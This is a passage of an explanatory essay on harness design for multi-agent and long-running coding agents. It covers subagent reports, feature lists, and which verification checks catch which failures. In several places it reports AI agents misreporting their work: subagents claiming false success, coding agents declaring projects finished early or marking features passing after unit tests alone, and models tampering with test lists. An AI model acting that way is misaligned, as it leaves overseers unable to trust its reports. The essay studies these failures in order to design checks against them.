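The coordinator often sees only a subagent's closing message, so it doesn't learn about failed tool calls, skipped files or assumptions that seemed unimportant at the time unless the subagent mentions them. *When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the coordinator starts a subagent, waits and reads a returned status. The coordinator continues if the status is "success", and otherwise records what happened and tries again. This catches failures that the subagent admits, but the coordinator can't tell from the status whether a success is real. It can then repeat a false claim in its own report,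 as may have happened in the file reviews in OverclaimBench.

An honest summary can also leave out details that a later subtask needs. Liu and colleagues measured a similar loss when the harness replaced an agent's older history with a summary. The agent's first attempts passed the relevant business check 84.5% of the time when the earlier results they needed were still available in full, and 77.2% of the time when the summary had removed them. Retries reduced the gap to about two points but required twice as many extra checks. Some of the gap may be due to differences in difficulty between the two groups of subtasks.

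This loss should matter most when the subtasks depend closely on one another, and Yuan and colleagues' results fit this. A single agent using DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 76.7% of command-line tasks, while three existing methods for dividing the work among agents solved between 67.5% and 71.5%. But on everyday assistant tasks, two of the three methods beat the single agent. Yuan and colleagues' system, which starts a subagent only where a single link connects the subtask to the rest of the work, solved 75.5% of the command-line tasks and beat all the other methods on the everyday ones.

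Even with the full record, it can be hard to tell which agent caused a failure. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that required a location within a five-minute walk. The coordinator noted the task's constraints at step 14, the browsing agent overlooked them at step 16, and the failure became visible at step 19. After a run fails, the researchers' method uses a model to write a goal, preconditions, key evidence and acceptance criteria for each subtask, then works backwards to find the error. On hand-designed systems, it found the responsible agent in 77.6% of cases, but the exact step in only 29.3%.

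Writing the acceptance criteria before the run would probably be more useful. The browsing agent's assignment would then include the five-minute limit, and the coordinator could check the result against it. A subagent's report should also include the exact values that other subtasks need, such as an arrival date, and anything the subagent assumed or left out. If the report also gives the result's location, the coordinator can inspect the result directly.

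### A feature list that starts with every test failing

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) addresses a similar handover problem between successive sessions of a coding agent. Most complex projects don't fit into one context window, so they take several sessions, each of which starts without memory of the earlier ones. In a later session, the agent could see that many features of a half-built program already worked and declare the project finished.

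Anthropic addressed this by having the first session write a detailed list of features and mark every one as failing. The list for a copy of the claude.ai website had more than 200 features, each with testing steps, according to ZenML's *LLMOps database*. One entry, quoted in a summary also titled *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, requires the "New chat" button to create a fresh conversation, and its test begins by opening the main page.

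Each later session then follows a routine, which the Chinese-language notes Seven Mental describe roughly as follows:

1. The agent reads the progress log and the project's version history.
2. It chooses one feature and builds it.
3. It tests the feature end to end in a browser.
4. If the test passes, it changes the feature's mark to passing, saves the code and updates the log.

The agent may change only the mark and must not delete or rewrite the test. According to ZenML, the list uses JSON, a strict data format, because the model was less likely to tamper with JSON than with ordinary formatted text.

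The list's main advantage is that untested features count as failing, so a new session can see how much is left even if the program already looks impressive. The end-to-end tests address another problem noted in the summary. Agents often marked features complete after running unit tests, without noticing that the user interface was broken.

The list still leaves some sources of error. A model writes it, so a feature missing from the list will probably be missing from the program. The coding agent sets the marks, so "passing" is only the agent's claim unless the harness reruns the test. A mark can also become outdated when work on another feature breaks the code. If each of 200 marks is correct 99.9% of the time and errors are independent, there is only an 82% chance that all of them are correct. For a website, one broken minor feature may be acceptable, but the parent goal should then state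 which features are essential.

### Which checks catch which failures

Before it stops, an agent can recheck every subtask, run integration tests that use several parts together, or compare the whole result with the original request.

| What went wrong | Recheck every subtask | Integration test | Compare with the original request |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent wrongly marked a subtask as done | Caught only if the new check is better than the old one | Often caught | Often caught |
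| A later subtask undid an earlier one | Caught, if the check is sound | Often caught | Often caught |
| The subtasks omit something | Missed | Caught only if the test needs the missing part | Caught, if the request states it or clearly implies it |
| The parts do not fit together | Missed | Caught, if the test combines those parts | Sometimes caught |

Rechecking is the easiest to automate because the checks already exist. With ten subtasks, checking each one when it is done and all of them again at the end takes 20 checks. Rechecking all the finished subtasks after each new one takes 55, but it shows immediately which subtask caused the damage. That seems worthwhile when damage is hard to repair. After any repair, the harness should run all the checks again, because the repair may break something else, as moving the blocks did.

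More checks also create more false rejections. If ten independent final checks each wrongly reject 2% of correctly finished tasks, together they will reject about 18% of them.

Integration tests are the most direct way to find misfits between parts, such as the join-and-grouping bug in SpecBench's database task. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, since ten parts form 45 pairs. The plan can help narrow down which combinations to test by showing which subtasks use one another's results. For the conference trip, a single test that follows the traveller from departure to return would find the night without a hotel.

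Outside checks on whole plans have helped with travel planning. Albayaydh and colleagues report that GPT-4's plans met all the requirements of a 2024 travel benchmark only 0.6% of the time, although they met individual requirements far more often. Stronger reasoning models reached about 10%, and the best combination of a reasoning model with outside verifiers and critics reached about 65%. These models are old, and the gain also depends on the models' ability to revise a rejected plan.

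Of the three checks, only comparing the result with the original request directly looks for omissions. As with the Universal Verifier's rubrics, the requirements should come from the request alone, because a checker that starts from the agent's plan may miss whatever the plan left out. The harness can add any unmet requirement to the plan as a new subtask. However, if the traveller never mentioned needing a visa, the comparison may miss it unless the checker also checks the traveller's nationality.
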